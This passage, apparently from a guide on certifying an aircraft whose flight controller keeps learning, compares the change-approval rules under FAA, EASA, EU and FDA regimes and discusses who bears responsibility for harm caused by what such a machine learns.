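Standards can provide methods where the law sets only goals. IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels, requires engineers to analyze how a change would affect safety before they make it. They then return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects and repeat the work from there. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. It makes no recommendation for or against this at level 1, which is where the example aircraft's allowance for learning falls.

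ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, classifies AI by how it affects safety and how well engineers can assess it. Class I covers technology that existing safety standards can handle. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties that matter and find additional methods to check them. Engineers cannot yet do this for Class III. A controller that adjusts a few bounded parameters might fit Class II, while a large network that rewrites itself in flight would probably fall into Class III.

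The report gives advice, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it as it could with a standard. A planned series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set requirements based on this work. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, describes a safety process for AI that continues with monitoring after sale. The industry standard that the FAA lists in its roadmap covers learned AI. These documents help engineers organise evidence, but none gives the maker of the example aircraft an accepted test for learning in flight.

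### One change under each set of rules

Suppose two of the example aircraft lose an elevator completely in their first year. The makers want to lower the minimum for each elevator's estimated effect from 0.2 to zero in every aircraft. They have compared the old and new versions on the same simulated damage, fed false sensor readings to the real flight computer, and flown an aircraft over an empty range with one elevator disconnected. This table shows how the change would be handled under each set of rules. For rules that do not cover aircraft directly, it uses a similar change to a product they do cover.

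| Rules | Product | Who decides | Main evidence | Is there a route for learning in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | The aircraft | The FAA, on the designer's application | Proof that the new version is safe, plus criteria for learning that the two sides would have to work out | No established one |
| EASA | The aircraft | EASA, on the designer's application | The same, while the rules on AI remain in draft | No established one |
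| Machinery Regulation | A loading robot whose safety function learns | An independent assessment body | Proof that no permitted change can create a hazard | Yes, within fixed limits |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | An implant | The provider, if the original assessment covered the change; otherwise an assessment body too | Technical documentation written before the change | Yes, for predetermined changes |
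| FDA | An implant | The manufacturer, if the change is in the approved plan; otherwise the FDA | The tests and pass marks in the plan | Yes, for changes in the plan |

Whether the implant's limit can later fall to zero depends on the plan the manufacturer wrote before approval. If the plan allowed this after certain tests, the manufacturer could run them and make the change. If it set 0.2 as the minimum, the manufacturer would be changing the plan itself and would probably need a new decision. It therefore helps to consider at the start which limits might prove wrong with experience.

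The example aircraft's makers can still approach the FAA, which works out criteria for novel AI with individual companies and encourages them to start with lower-risk projects such as small uncrewed aircraft. Such a project might let the aircraft learn over a test range, but it would not give the makers a general right to fly a learning aircraft over towns. At the end of 2026, neither regulator had published a method for obtaining that right.

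The makers could instead seek approval for a frozen model with memory, which would fit the FAA's category of learned AI. If the frozen model saved nearly as many damaged aircraft as the online learner, the easier approval might be a good reason to choose it. If it saved far fewer, the makers would have a strong argument for asking regulators to give learning AI a higher priority, but not for flying without approval.

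### Who is responsible for what a machine has learned

Approval does not settle who is to blame if the aircraft later learns something harmful. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that for some learning machines the answer may be nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
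2. A machine that keeps learning develops behaviour that neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control.
3. So it is not fair to hold any of them responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using machines that keep learning, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot fill.

This argument is serious because it does not depend on anyone being careless. The makers of the example aircraft could follow every step of change control, and it could still learn to hold its elevators at the wrong angle and crash into a house. No engineer would have chosen that angle or could have known that the aircraft would learn it, and the remote pilot would have had less than a second to react. Blaming the pilot would be unfair, and blaming the engineer who wrote the learning rule seems little better.

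The usual reply is that people who choose to deploy a learning machine accept responsibility for its unpredictable behaviour along with its benefits. The aircraft's owners knew that it would learn things nobody could predict, and they flew it over houses anyway. They may not have controlled the elevators, but they decided whether and where it flew and how much it could learn. Similarly, a person who keeps a tiger cannot predict when it will attack, but few people would accept that as an excuse if it did.

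In Britain, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally lets people on the ground recover damages from an aircraft's owner without proving negligence. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability requires courts to consider a product's ability to continue learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer that designs a product to learn can't easily escape liability by arguing that the harmful behaviour appeared later.

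The reply works well for compensation, but less well for blame. It is fair for a company to pay for harm it could not have prevented, because it took the profit and can buy insurance, but that doesn't mean anybody at the company did wrong. Matthias is right that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for the particular thing the machine learned. But people can still deserve blame for deploying it without enough evidence, setting its limits too wide or ignoring a warning.

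Limits also narrow the gap that Matthias describes. If the makers let a few parameters vary within a range they have tested, they can't predict which values the aircraft will learn, but they know the worst those values can do. They know and control the range, so they can fairly be held responsible for choosing it. His argument applies most strongly to a large network that can change freely, which is also the controller with the weakest case for approval.

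The FAA treats AI as a tool that cannot be accountable, and holds its designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. This prevents a company from blaming "the AI", but it does not divide the work among the designer, maintainer and owner. If those three wait until after an accident to divide it, each will have a reason to blame the others.

### Duties to assign beforehand

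Each duty should go to a named person or organisation with the information, time and authority to carry it out. For the example aircraft, the division could be:

| Duty | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Set the learning rule and its limits, and state what the tests did not cover | The makers |
| Approve or reject each new version | A named engineer outside the development team |
| Choose the routes, and stop flights when the evidence no longer supports them | The owners |
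| Report every change of parts to the makers | The maintenance company |
| Guide the aircraft to a landing place once it is flying steadily | The remote pilot |
| Keep flight recordings and give them to investigators | The owners, with a copy outside their control |
| Compensate people on the ground | The owners and their insurer, who may recover the money from the makers |

The remote pilot has no duty in the first second after damage. A contract that gave the pilot "overall responsibility for the flight" would blame the pilot for an accident they had no power to prevent. The engineer who approves new versions needs the authority to refuse one even when customers are waiting, and should not lose pay or promotion for doing so.

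The owners also need a plan in case the makers go out of business. Nobody would then investigate false starts, test replacement sensors or correct the monitor, but the aircraft would keep learning. The contract should give the owners access to the software, the test records and the tools to build a new version. If they cannot find another company to take over the makers' duties, they should switch learning off and keep the aircraft away from towns.
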